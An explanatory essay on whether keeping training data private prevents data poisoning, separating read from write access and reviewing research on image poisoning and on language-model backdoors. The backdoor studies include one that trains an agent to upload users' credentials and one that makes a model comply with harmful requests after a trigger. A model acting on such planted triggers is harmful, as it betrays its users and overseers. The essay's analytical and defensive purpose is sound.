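# Do closed training datasets make data poisoning infeasible in practice?

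## What is claimed, and what "closed" can mean

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data, the large collection of examples it learns from. Training adjusts the model's weights, which may be billions of numbers, until its outputs fit those examples, so anyone who can add or alter examples can influence the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the technique to attacks on software that detected computer worms in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008.

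A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker wrote, changed or caused someone to record. In the formulation used by *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), a company with a dataset D looks for the model f that minimises a loss ℓ(D, f), roughly the total error on D. An attacker adds a set D_p of m poisoned samples, and the company unknowingly minimises ℓ(D ∪ D_p, f) instead. If D holds n samples, the poisoning rate is m/(n + m). The attacker doesn't change the loss function or the training code. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls tampering with the training procedure itself "model poisoning", and criticises researchers for using "poisoning" alone for both kinds of attack. Model poisoning requires a break-in or a dishonest supplier of models, so whether the company publishes its data makes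 little difference to that kind of attack.

NIST's taxonomy distinguishes availability attacks, which make the model worse for everybody, from targeted attacks, which make it err on a few particular inputs, and from backdoor attacks, which make it misbehave only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. In the standard example of a backdoor, from 2017, researchers added stickers to pictures of stop signs in a training set, which taught an image classifier to misread stop signs with a sticker. A backdoor takes more effort because the attacker must both poison the training data and get the trigger into the model's input when it is in use. It is also the hardest of these attacks to notice, because the model behaves normally on clean inputs and passes ordinary tests. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker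 wanted.

Data enters a model at more than one point. For a large language model, *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text the developer collected in bulk; instruction tuning, on requests paired with good answers; and preference learning, on answers that people have compared or rated. Customers may then fine-tune the finished model on their own data. Some companies also train on deployment data, meaning records of the product in use. The training population then becomes part of the attack surface, as *WAPP* (2026) notes of web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic. Different people supply the data at each stage, so an outsider may be able to reach the training data at one stage but not another, even at the same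 company.

### The claim and its proponents

The strongest form of the claim is that poisoning a commercial model is feasible only in the laboratory, so the threat is mostly academic. To poison a model, the argument goes, an attacker must get samples into its training data, which companies treat as a trade secret and keep on machines that outsiders cannot reach. Even if a sample got in, it would have to get past cleaning and survive later stages of training that the attacker does not control. The attacker also could not test the attack beforehand without a copy of the data. On this view, published attacks work because researchers start by giving the attacker access.

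Credible sources have made parts of this argument, but with more qualifications than its strong form. *It doesn't take much to make machine-learning algorithms go awry* (The Economist, 8 April 2023) cites Alina Oprea, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, who says that companies usually train safety-critical systems on closed datasets that human workers curate and label, and that poisoned data "would not go unnoticed there". Her comment is only about safety-critical systems. The article also warns that much AI training data comes from the open web, which leaves models susceptible to poisoning, and its subtitle adds that large language models could make the problem worse.

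The protection Oprea describes also comes from the workers who look at the data, not from secrecy. The same workers would catch the same bad sample in a dataset that the company published. Oprea is not sceptical about poisoning in general. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy she wrote with Vassilev and colleagues (2025), includes the internet data behind large models among the things that attackers can manipulate.

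He and colleagues make the fuller case, for language models. They point out that large developers typically disclose neither their pretraining nor their post-training data. This applies to Meta's downloadable Llama models as well as OpenAI's GPTs. Most researchers who publish attacks nonetheless assume that the attacker can inject or modify samples, which He and colleagues find poorly justified. Developers also clean and supervise their data. Meta's engineers put the web text for Llama through safety filters, text extraction and quality filters, some of which are models, and developers supervise the people who write and annotate post-training data. Finally, an attacker who poisons instruction tuning doesn't control the preference learning that follows, which may dilute or overwrite what the model learned from the poisoned samples.

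This position paper reports no attacks and no measurements of any company's defences. It shows that earlier researchers had not done enough to justify their assumptions about access. It also describes two ways an attacker could reach closed training data. Developers draw on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which anyone can edit shortly before a snapshot is taken, and an attacker can join the crowdworkers who annotate preference data. The paper calls for researchers to test such routes, which suggests that keeping datasets private has not already settled the question.

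An older survey, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), supports the complaint about the literature. It says nobody knows how well worst-case attacks would work against realistic production systems, and it points to studies in which the attacker controls almost the entire training set, where success is unsurprising. The survey considers attacks more realistic, and viable against production systems, when they need only a small fraction of the data. Later evidence on that point weighs against the claim. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a result in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, though the objection about access still stands.

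### Closed to reading, closed to writing, or of unknown origin

The strong claim is that because a company keeps its data private, outsiders cannot affect it. The word "closed" makes the gap between the two look smaller than it is, because people use it for at least three conditions. It can mean that outsiders cannot see the data or learn what it contains. It can also mean that they cannot influence what enters the data, either directly or through a source the company uses, or that they do not know where the data comes from.

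A "closed" dataset can be one that outsiders cannot read, one that they cannot add to, or both. Suppose a newspaper keeps every letter it receives from the public in a locked archive, prints none of them, and trains a model on the archive to draft replies. Outsiders cannot read the archive, but they can add to it by sending a letter. If forty people send in the same false story about a local builder, the archive will hold forty copies of it. Conversely, a laboratory that publishes a finished dataset, along with a checksum that would expose any later change to the files, lets everyone read the data without giving anyone write access.

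Security researchers have for some time distinguished between being able to write to a training set and being able to read it. *Truth Serum* (2022) shows that an attacker with write access can gain some read access to other people's private entries. By tampering with less than 0.1% of the training data, the researchers made several known methods of extracting private information from a model work better. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) likewise considers an adversary who contributes a small set of samples but has no access to the training pipeline, the loss function or the weights, and does not know the private records they are after. NIST lists control of training data among an attacker's capabilities and treats the attacker's knowledge separately.

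Ordinary products can let outsiders add data to a company's training set even when the set isn't public. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that Google trained word-prediction models on data from Android phones, and that an adversary with a handful of Android devices or Reddit accounts could put data into company training sets.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that an outsider who has not breached a company's database can only inject new samples, and it calls direct changes to the existing data "perhaps less realistic". A company that guards its servers well can therefore largely set aside the risk that an outsider alters its existing records, but it still has to ask who is sending it new data.

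Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act now discourages secrecy about sources by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The summaries so far give little detail. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, although the official template asks for domains. In its evaluation of Anthropic's summary, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the lab found a description of only one individual dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Such vagueness makes it harder for an attacker to target one particular source. It offers little protection where a company crawls very widely, because the attacker can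 post in many places without needing to know which of them the crawler visited.

### Three pipelines

How much closure protects depends on where a company's data comes from, and three pipelines cover most of the range.

Suppose a manufacturer trains a vision system to spot cracks in railway axles. Its staff photograph axles in its own workshop, its inspectors label every picture, and its engineers then freeze the dataset and train on it once. Oprea's remark fits this case well, and the claim is strongest here. But if the engineers started from a general image model that someone else published, they inherited whatever that model had learned.

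A language model that learns from web text and commissioned data is far from that. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl and other public datasets, pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, non-public data from third parties, interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex (subject to users' settings), synthetic data from OpenAI's own and outside models, and examples written by vendors and experienced professionals. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of collection, four weeks before it put the model on the EU market. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has a similar list, which includes datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, users' feedback, chats that users allow Anthropic to use, and data from employees' use of internal versions. Neither company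 publishes the resulting dataset, so both datasets are closed in the usual sense of the word.

The coding assistant follows the practice of Cursor, a code editor whose maker trains its own models. Its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day according to Cursor, and the company trains new versions on the suggestions that users accept and reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains Composer, its larger assistant. It releases a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, turns these into reward signals, updates the weights, runs a set of tests, and releases the next checkpoint, as often as every five hours. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Composer 2.5 builds on an outside open checkpoint, the same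 one as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, though *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* adds that Cursor is training new models from scratch.

| Pipeline | Source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| In-house dataset | Photographs from the workshop | Staff, and anyone who handles the axles before the camera does |
| In-house dataset | Labels | The company's inspectors |
| In-house dataset | Base model, if there is one | Its publisher, and whoever could write to the publisher's data |
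| Language model | Crawled pages and public datasets | Anyone who can publish or edit a page, or upload to a repository |
| Language model | Private data from third parties | The supplier, its staff and the supplier's own sources |
| Language model | Commissioned examples and ratings | Vendors' workers and hired professionals |
| Language model | Conversations and feedback | Any user whose settings permit training |
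| Language model | Synthetic data | No outsider directly, but anyone who influenced the model that generates it |
| Coding assistant | Base model | Its developer, and whoever could write to the developer's data |
| Coding assistant | Simulated coding tasks | Staff, and the authors of any outside code in the tasks |
| Coding assistant | Reactions to suggestions | Any user whose activity the company trains on |
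| Coding assistant | Code that the assistant reads at work | Users, and the authors of any outside code in their projects |

An attacker needs more than write access. A user can submit a rating, but one rating may have no effect, and a filter may discard a page before it is used for training.

### The order of the questions

*FRAME* (2025), a framework for scoring the risk of attacks on machine learning, keeps several factors apart that the strong claim runs together: the ability to manipulate training data, access to the labels, validation of the data, how often the model retrains, and knowledge of the training data. An assessor looking at a particular company does best to put the questions in an order that lets an early answer end the inquiry:

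1. What goes into training at every stage, including any base model?
2. Who outside the company can write to each of those sources? If the answer is truly nobody, closure has done its work, and only insiders and break-ins remain.
3. What would such a person need to know about the rest of the data, and could they guess it without seeing it?
4. How many samples could they get in, as an absolute number and as a share of the whole?
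5. How often does the company retrain, and so how many attempts does an attacker get?
6. What checks stand between a new sample and the training run, and between the trained model and its users?

Whether outsiders can read the data matters only from the third question on. Checks come last because judging a filter requires knowing who might send material through it, and how much.

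## What an attacker cannot do without seeing the data

An outsider may be able to add samples to a company's training set without seeing the rest of it. How much the missing information limits them depends on how they make the poison. Many published attacks calculate each poisoned sample using the victim's own data, while other attacks need little more than a phrase that nobody else uses.

### Poison calculated from the victim's data

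Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, set out the calculation for image classifiers. The attacker has one target picture x_t, say of a parrot, and wants the finished classifier to give it the wrong label y_adv, "dog". They cannot touch the parrot picture or mislabel anything. They can only make changes, too slight for a person to notice, to some of the dog pictures in the training set. Call those pictures X_p, the untouched rest X_c, and the correct labels Y. The attacker then faces one problem inside another:

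- Outer problem: choose X_p to minimise L_adv(x_t, y_adv; θ*(X_p)), which is low when the model calls the parrot a dog.
- Inner problem: θ*(X_p) is the set of weights θ that minimises L_train(X_c ∪ X_p, Y; θ).

The inner problem is the company's ordinary training run. Each candidate set of poison leads to a different trained model, so the attacker would have to train the company's model on the company's data to score even one exactly. The attack therefore seems to need full knowledge.

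For small models, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write down the direction in which to change a poisoned sample x so as to raise the loss L on clean validation data:

∇ₓL + (∂w/∂x)ᵀ ∇_w L

Here w is the trained weights, and ∂w/∂x measures how much they would shift if x changed slightly. This derivative depends on every other training sample.

Deep networks are too large for the exact calculation, so Huang and colleagues approximated it by looking only two training steps ahead. They averaged the result over 24 partly trained models, each at a different stage of training, and regularly restarted the models from new random weights. Poison calculated on a single model did not work on others.

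*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), by the same five researchers and two others, describes a method that needs much less computation. A network learns by moving its weights in the direction that most reduces its error, which is given by the gradient. The method alters training pictures until they push the weights in about the same direction that would make the model misread the target. The attacker needs one trained model and the pictures to be altered, but not precise knowledge of the rest of the training set. On ImageNet, a public collection of over a million labelled pictures, the method took less than four GPU-hours, compared with the researchers' estimate of over 500 GPU-days for MetaPoison.

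### Substitutes for the model and for the data

An attacker who doesn't have the company's model can train a substitute, called a surrogate, calculate the poison on it, and hope the effect transfers. They can also substitute other data for the training data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) distinguishes attacks that use "surrogate learners" from those that use "surrogate data". Only surrogate data is directly relevant to closed datasets, but much of the evidence for transfer concerns surrogate learners.

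*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), for instance, reports that its attacks generally still worked when the attacker guessed wrong about the defender's training algorithm, loss function or regularisation (the penalty that keeps a model simple). These tests did not vary what the attacker knew about the data. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the attacker knows nothing about how the victim will train but can alter any example in the training set, which no outsider can do with a private dataset.

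The best-known demonstrations on a commercial system have the same limit. Both date from 2020 and used Google's Cloud AutoML, which trained an image classifier on whatever a customer uploaded without revealing the architecture or training method. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10, a public set of small pictures with 50,000 for training, after altering some of the dogs. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 250 altered pictures, or 0.5% of the training set, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, and accuracy on other pictures hardly changed. Geiping and colleagues uploaded just under 950,000 ImageNet pictures, with 0.1% altered to make the model label one picture of an otter as a Labrador retriever. In five training runs, the wrong label was always among the model's top five guesses but came first only once. This attack also required larger changes to the pictures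 than their other experiments.

These tests showed that hiding the model isn't enough to prevent poisoning, but the researchers supplied all the data themselves, so the tests don't show that hiding the data also fails.

Geiping and colleagues came closer in a smaller experiment. They trained the surrogate on a random half of ImageNet, calculated the poison, and then trained the victim on a new random half of the combined clean and poisoned pictures. The attack worked in four of five runs, and in three of five when 70% of the data was removed on each side. Five runs is very few, and both sides still drew on the same collection. The experiment therefore represents an attacker who has correctly guessed what kind of pictures the company uses and has collected many similar ones.

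Whether an attacker can find a stand-in for the private data varies a great deal between companies. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), a study of tampering with a model's weights, points out that many tasks have public benchmark datasets that could serve this purpose, and calls it poor practice to rely on secrecy for defence. Common Crawl is public and is an excellent stand-in for the web text used to train a language model. But an attacker may find nothing close to a set of railway axle photographs taken under one workshop's lamps.

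A poor stand-in also misleads the attacker about their chances. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) explains that poison calculated on partial data may exploit gaps that the victim's fuller data fills, so the attack looks stronger in the attacker's tests than it will be against the victim. In the linear approximation that Demontis and colleagues use, the fraction of an attack's effect that carries over to the target is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate model's gradient and the target's. An attacker without the target model can't measure that angle and can only choose a surrogate of roughly the right complexity, or use several surrogates together. In one of Geiping and colleagues' tests, poison made using a single type of network succeeded 45% of the time on that type and 8% on a very different one, but using a mixture of three types raised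 the 8% to 35%.

Most research on poisoning large language models has since focused on other kinds of attacks. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks that insert a word or change the style of a sentence, and most of these rely on a trigger.

### Why a rare trigger needs less knowledge

The training loss is a sum over clean and poisoned samples. In the parrot attack, the clean samples make the attacker's task harder because every clean picture of a bird pushes the model towards calling the parrot a bird. Geiping and colleagues found that ordinary training on clean data steadily raised the attacker's loss. The poison has to overcome this effect, so it helps the attacker to know how strong it is.

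If the attacker picks a trigger that appears nowhere in the clean data, such as a long made-up word, the model can learn how to respond to it only from the poisoned samples, and it can fit those without getting any clean sample wrong. The attacker therefore has no competing evidence to measure and nothing to optimise. They still need to know the language, the format and roughly what the model is for. They also need confidence that the trigger is rare, which they can get for a made-up word by searching for it online.

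This argument is based on how training works, and not everyone classifies backdoors this way. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) list knowledge of the training data as one requirement of a backdoor attack. They also say that rough knowledge is sometimes enough, and that an attacker on an image classifier may be able to use some images that aren't the victim's own. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an attacker can know what kind of data a company uses without having read it.

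Labels make a bigger difference. An attacker who writes a web page for a language model to learn from controls both the trigger and the text the model learns to predict after it, whereas an image classifier learns from labels that the company assigns. A supplier could still try to poison the classifier without seeing any photographs in the dataset, by dabbing yellow paint on every sound axle it sends to the workshop. The inspectors would label those axles correctly, but the model might come to treat yellow paint as a sign of soundness and pass a cracked axle with the same dab. The effect would probably be weaker than with false labels, because the model can already recognise a sound axle by its surface.

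False claims without a trigger fall between the cases of the parrot and the made-up word. Forty letters with an invented story about a local builder could sway the newspaper's model if the archive holds nothing else about him, but probably won't if it holds four thousand honest letters about his work. An outsider can't see how much the archive holds, so when the subject might be well covered, secrecy keeps the attacker from knowing whether the attack is likely to work.

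### What the attacker has to guess

Even with a rare trigger, an attacker who can't see the dataset doesn't know how much of the poison will reach it. Geiping and colleagues describe an attacker who puts 1,000 poisoned images on social media, where the victim collects 300 of them. If a filter then discarded half, 150 would remain. The attacker could make up for this by posting more, but that would cost more and increase the risk that somebody notices.

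Losing some of the poisoned samples does not ruin the others. Huang and colleagues computed 5,000 poisoned dog images as a set, gave the victim only 500 of them, and found that these worked better than 500 computed as a complete set. An attacker can therefore plan for losses, but still doesn't know how large they will be. A company can make its collection hard to predict by keeping its list of sources private, although some public sources have known collection dates.

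How the company processes the data after collecting it can matter more. Image classifiers commonly train on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1%, Geiping and colleagues succeeded every time against a model trained without this step and 32.5% of the time against a model trained with it. When they included the same cropping and mirroring in their calculation, success rose to 91%. Secrecy about processing therefore protects a company only where its processing is unusual. Cropping is standard, so any attacker would allow for it. It is harder to guess how a language-model developer scores web pages, removes near-copies and weights each source. A developer that repeats trusted sources several times and samples the rest thinly could greatly change a page's effect, and the attacker wouldn't know whether the effect would be stronger or weaker.

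Where the company assigns the labels, the attacker has to guess those too. Suciu and colleagues tried to poison a detector of malicious Android apps by adding features of malware to harmless apps, so that the detector would learn to treat those features as harmless. The attack works only if the altered apps are still labeled harmless. The researchers submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals VirusTotal still rated harmless, 10,536 kept that label. An attacker would lose about one in nine, which isn't much. But VirusTotal is open to anyone, so an attacker can check the labels in advance, which nobody outside the axle manufacturer can do with its inspectors.

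Security companies also hide which properties of a file or message (its features) their models use. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* cites work in which poison still transferred, but with less effect, when the attacker had limited knowledge of the features.

Not seeing the data also makes it harder for an attacker to test a poison in advance. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can run experiments to see whether the poison works with it. Few outsiders could afford to train a model on ten trillion tokens, even if they knew the procedure. They would have to test their poison on a smaller open model and hope that the result carries over.

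### Finding out whether the poison was used

Once the company releases the model, the attacker can enter the trigger and see how the model responds. Huang and colleagues describe a harmless version of this check. A photographer alters pictures before publishing them so that any model trained on them will misread one target picture that only the photographer knows. If a company's model misreads that picture, the company probably trained on the photographs.

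A positive result is good evidence when a clean model would be unlikely to behave that way by chance, and stronger evidence if a version of the product from before the attacker released the poison behaves normally. The attacker learns much less from a negative result, because the company may never have collected the samples, a filter may have removed them, later training may have overwritten their effect, or there may have been too few. Chance also affects the result. Huang and colleagues trained 72 models on the same data with 0.5% poison, changing only the random seed, and the attack succeeded on some models and failed on others.

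A company that returns a single answer, without scores or alternatives, reveals less about a partly successful attack. In the otter test, an attacker who saw only the first guess would have concluded four times out of five that the poison had done nothing, although the top five guesses showed an effect in every run. With text, an attacker can partly get around this by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

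Attackers also need access to the model to check whether their poison worked. In a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, Grosse and colleagues found that companies generally either let people query the model and see its outputs or allow neither. An outsider cannot query a crack detector that runs only inside the factory, but can query a public chatbot as often as they like once it is released. If the poison failed, they must wait for the next training run, which comes sooner if the model is retrained often.

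### The attacks that secrecy hinders most

Secrecy helps most against attacks meant to make a model worse for everybody, which are weak even without it. Huang and colleagues raised a model's overall error by only a few percentage points when they used their method this way. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports accuracy losses of about 3 points for a simple linear classifier and 1.7 for a small neural network in its most effective settings. Poison calculated on either of these did much less harm to other models, though poison calculated on a better-chosen surrogate model worked on all the models tested. Demontis and colleagues also consider general damage much harder to transfer between models than an attack on a few chosen inputs.

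A fixed amount of poison becomes less effective on each target as the attacker adds more targets. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data and increased the number of target images from one to two and then four, the success rate per target fell from 90% to 65% and then 36%. An attacker who wants to cause errors everywhere needs far more poison or far better information about the data, which is hidden when the dataset is closed.

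Attacks that target one chosen input without a trigger lose less effectiveness when the attacker can't see the data, and how much they lose depends on how closely the attacker's stand-in data and model match the real ones. Keeping the data closed gives the axle manufacturer real protection against these attacks, because an attacker would need similar photographs, a similar model and some way to check the result. A developer that trains on web text gets less protection, since the attacker can study much the same text.

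A backdoor with a rare trigger is the attack least hindered by closed data. The attacker needs neither the clean data nor the victim's model to build it, and can test the finished model by typing the trigger. The attacker still can't be sure how many poisoned samples will reach the training run, or whether that number will be enough.

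## How many poisoned samples an attack needs

Most companies, even those that use a fair amount of outside material, could stop worrying about outsiders if an attacker had to supply a tenth of the training data. But knowing that nearly all of its data is clean helps a company much less if a few hundred poisoned samples are enough.

### The survey evidence for the claim

The best evidence that outsiders rarely have enough access comes from a survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, conducted between April and July 2023. In it, 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said it was publicly accessible. Only 4.7% said outsiders could access both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, both of which a backdoor attack requires.

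The researchers compared these answers with the attacks catalogued in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered 10 to 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. The shares were somewhat lower in papers on backdoors, at 10 to 30% in 20 of 32 papers and less than 10% in the rest. To estimate how much an outsider could alter in practice, the researchers used the share of each company's training data that came from public sources. About 30% of respondents used no public data, and another 20% used some but less than 10%. The least common share was 10 to 30%, the range that most papers assume an attacker can alter, and under 11% of respondents reported it. Grosse and colleagues conclude that published attacks often assume the attacker can do more than is realistic.

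The survey is weaker evidence about today's large developers. The researchers recruited unpaid respondents through their own contacts, social media, LinkedIn and Slack groups, so the sample is self-selected. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. More than half worked with inputs of only 10 to 1,000 features (a feature might be one column of a spreadsheet), and datasets like ImageNet were uncommon. A company training a language model on trillions of tokens has little in common with most of these respondents, and its practices may also have changed since 2023.

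The questionnaire also asked about "accessibility" without separating read access from write access, so the newspaper with its locked archive of readers' letters could truthfully have answered that outsiders had no access. Among respondents whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but at least 42% used some, and 10% got more than three-quarters of their data there. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models that someone else had trained. The 71.6% is therefore good evidence that outsiders rarely have access to the finished dataset, but much weaker evidence that they can't influence what goes into it.

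### Testing number against share

Comparing companies with papers in this way assumes that an attack's success depends on the share of the data the attacker controls. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), the source of the figure of 250 malicious documents.

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The largest model therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half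 and on double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They ran each setup with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

The attack used a simple backdoor meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, which measures how unpredictable each token is. They took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of success. The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

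The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of what the largest model read, that is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

Earlier work on poisoning at this stage had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the text. For the largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, some 600 times as many as the attack needed. The gap widens as datasets grow:

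| Training text | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | about 6 million |

The last row is arithmetic only, since Souly and colleagues tested nothing near the size of GPT-6 Astra's training text.

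The charts Anthropic published with the results show when each model learned the backdoor. The two largest models began responding to the trigger after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smallest needed roughly 150 to 250, and when its training data contained only 250 in total, it learned the backdoor later and less strongly than the others. Halving or doubling the smallest model's clean text made little difference. The minimum for the larger models may therefore be not far above the 100 documents that failed, but the researchers tested no number between 100 and 250.

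They then tested another behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how often a training batch contained poison and how much of the batch it made up. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on.

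Packing many poisoned samples into one batch made each of them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In an extreme version, the researchers trained three checkpoints on batches made up entirely of poisoned samples. All three learned the backdoor after four batches, though the latest had already been trained on about four times as much clean text as the earliest. That took over 4,000 poisoned samples (four batches of 1,024), far more than 250. These experiments support the claim that the required number stays about the same as the clean data grows, but the number depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is spread across batches.

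### Fine-tuning

A company's fine-tuning set is much smaller than its pretraining data, and hired workers often write the examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, to comply with those that contained a trigger. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed.

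The same held for GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the German backdoor, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than the size of the set. On a set of 1,000 examples, cutting the rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. An outsider usually can't see or change this setting.

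For the Llama tests, the researchers fitted a formula to the success rate, where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Solving the formula for β at a 50% success rate gives about 17 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000, so the attacker would need about three more examples for a hundred times as much data. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one summarizes their tests but is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

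### Why the number can stay the same

A rare trigger meets no competing evidence in the clean data, and this may also explain why adding clean data changes so little. If m poisoned samples contain the trigger and k clean samples happen to include the same words, the poisoned share of the samples that bear on it is

m / (m + k).

If nobody else uses the trigger, k is zero and this share is 100%, however large the dataset is. The rest of the data can still weaken the backdoor, because every update changes weights that the backdoor also uses. In the Pythia tests, however, further training on clean text weakened it only slowly.

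For the false story about the local builder, k is the number of honest letters about him, and an attacker would probably need more forgeries as k rises. The fixed number should therefore hold for triggers rare in the clean data, but there's no good reason to expect it to hold for false claims about a subject many people write about.

The main result has another possible explanation. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and in the main comparison they were also trained on more clean text. The extra text could have weakened the attack by diluting the poison while the larger model size strengthened it, so that the required number of poisoned samples stayed about the same. The runs with half and double the text separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range. The fine-tuning tests kept the model fixed and varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold, which made very little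 difference. So dilution seems to have a weak effect, at least for behaviours as simple as these.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything can't avoid the clean data in this way, and for that aim the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares ε of randomly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. If P is the perplexity on clean text, the damage roughly followed a power law:

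Δ(ε) = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

If the attacker has a fixed number m of poisoned samples in a dataset of n, ε is about m/n, and the damage shrinks towards zero as n grows.

In the simplest theory, a would be 2. A small share of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and because training has already brought the clean model to a minimum of its loss, a short move raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the distance. The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The researchers suggest this is because much of what the model learns comes from rare examples. Both a and C rose with model size in their tests, so size does not make a model immune. But an outsider with a few hundred documents has no realistic chance of degrading a large model for everyone.

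### Harder behaviours

Writing gibberish and switching to German are easy behaviours for a model to learn, and of limited use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues also didn't put their poisoned models through realistic post-training, which may remove a backdoor, and their largest model was small by current standards. Later experiments have used even smaller models, but have tested behaviours that would be more useful to an attacker.

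In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) taught an agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) to upload its user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor met that threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

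This supports the view that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed is many times higher than in the GPT-3.5-turbo tests. The trigger may be part of the reason. Every poisoned conversation had a clean version that differed only in the year and the extra command, so the model had to learn to tell the two apart by the date. Near the threshold, success depended partly on chance. Four runs on the same mixture, differing only in the random seed, had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

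Clean data also helped to hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the models that learned the behaviour also uploaded credentials on ordinary requests, which would make them easy to catch. An outsider slipping material into a large company's dataset would never add nearly enough to outnumber the clean data. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in this experiment, a narrower range than in the pretraining tests. Pallakonda and colleagues also assume an attacker who publishes the model and controls all of its training.

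*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) also offers evidence from fine-tuning that the clean data can matter after all. The researchers fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma-3-4b, on poisoned examples that taught it to adopt a persona linked to the name Michael. With 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, the persona appeared 77.3% of the time with that name. With 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples, it appeared 7.7% of the time.

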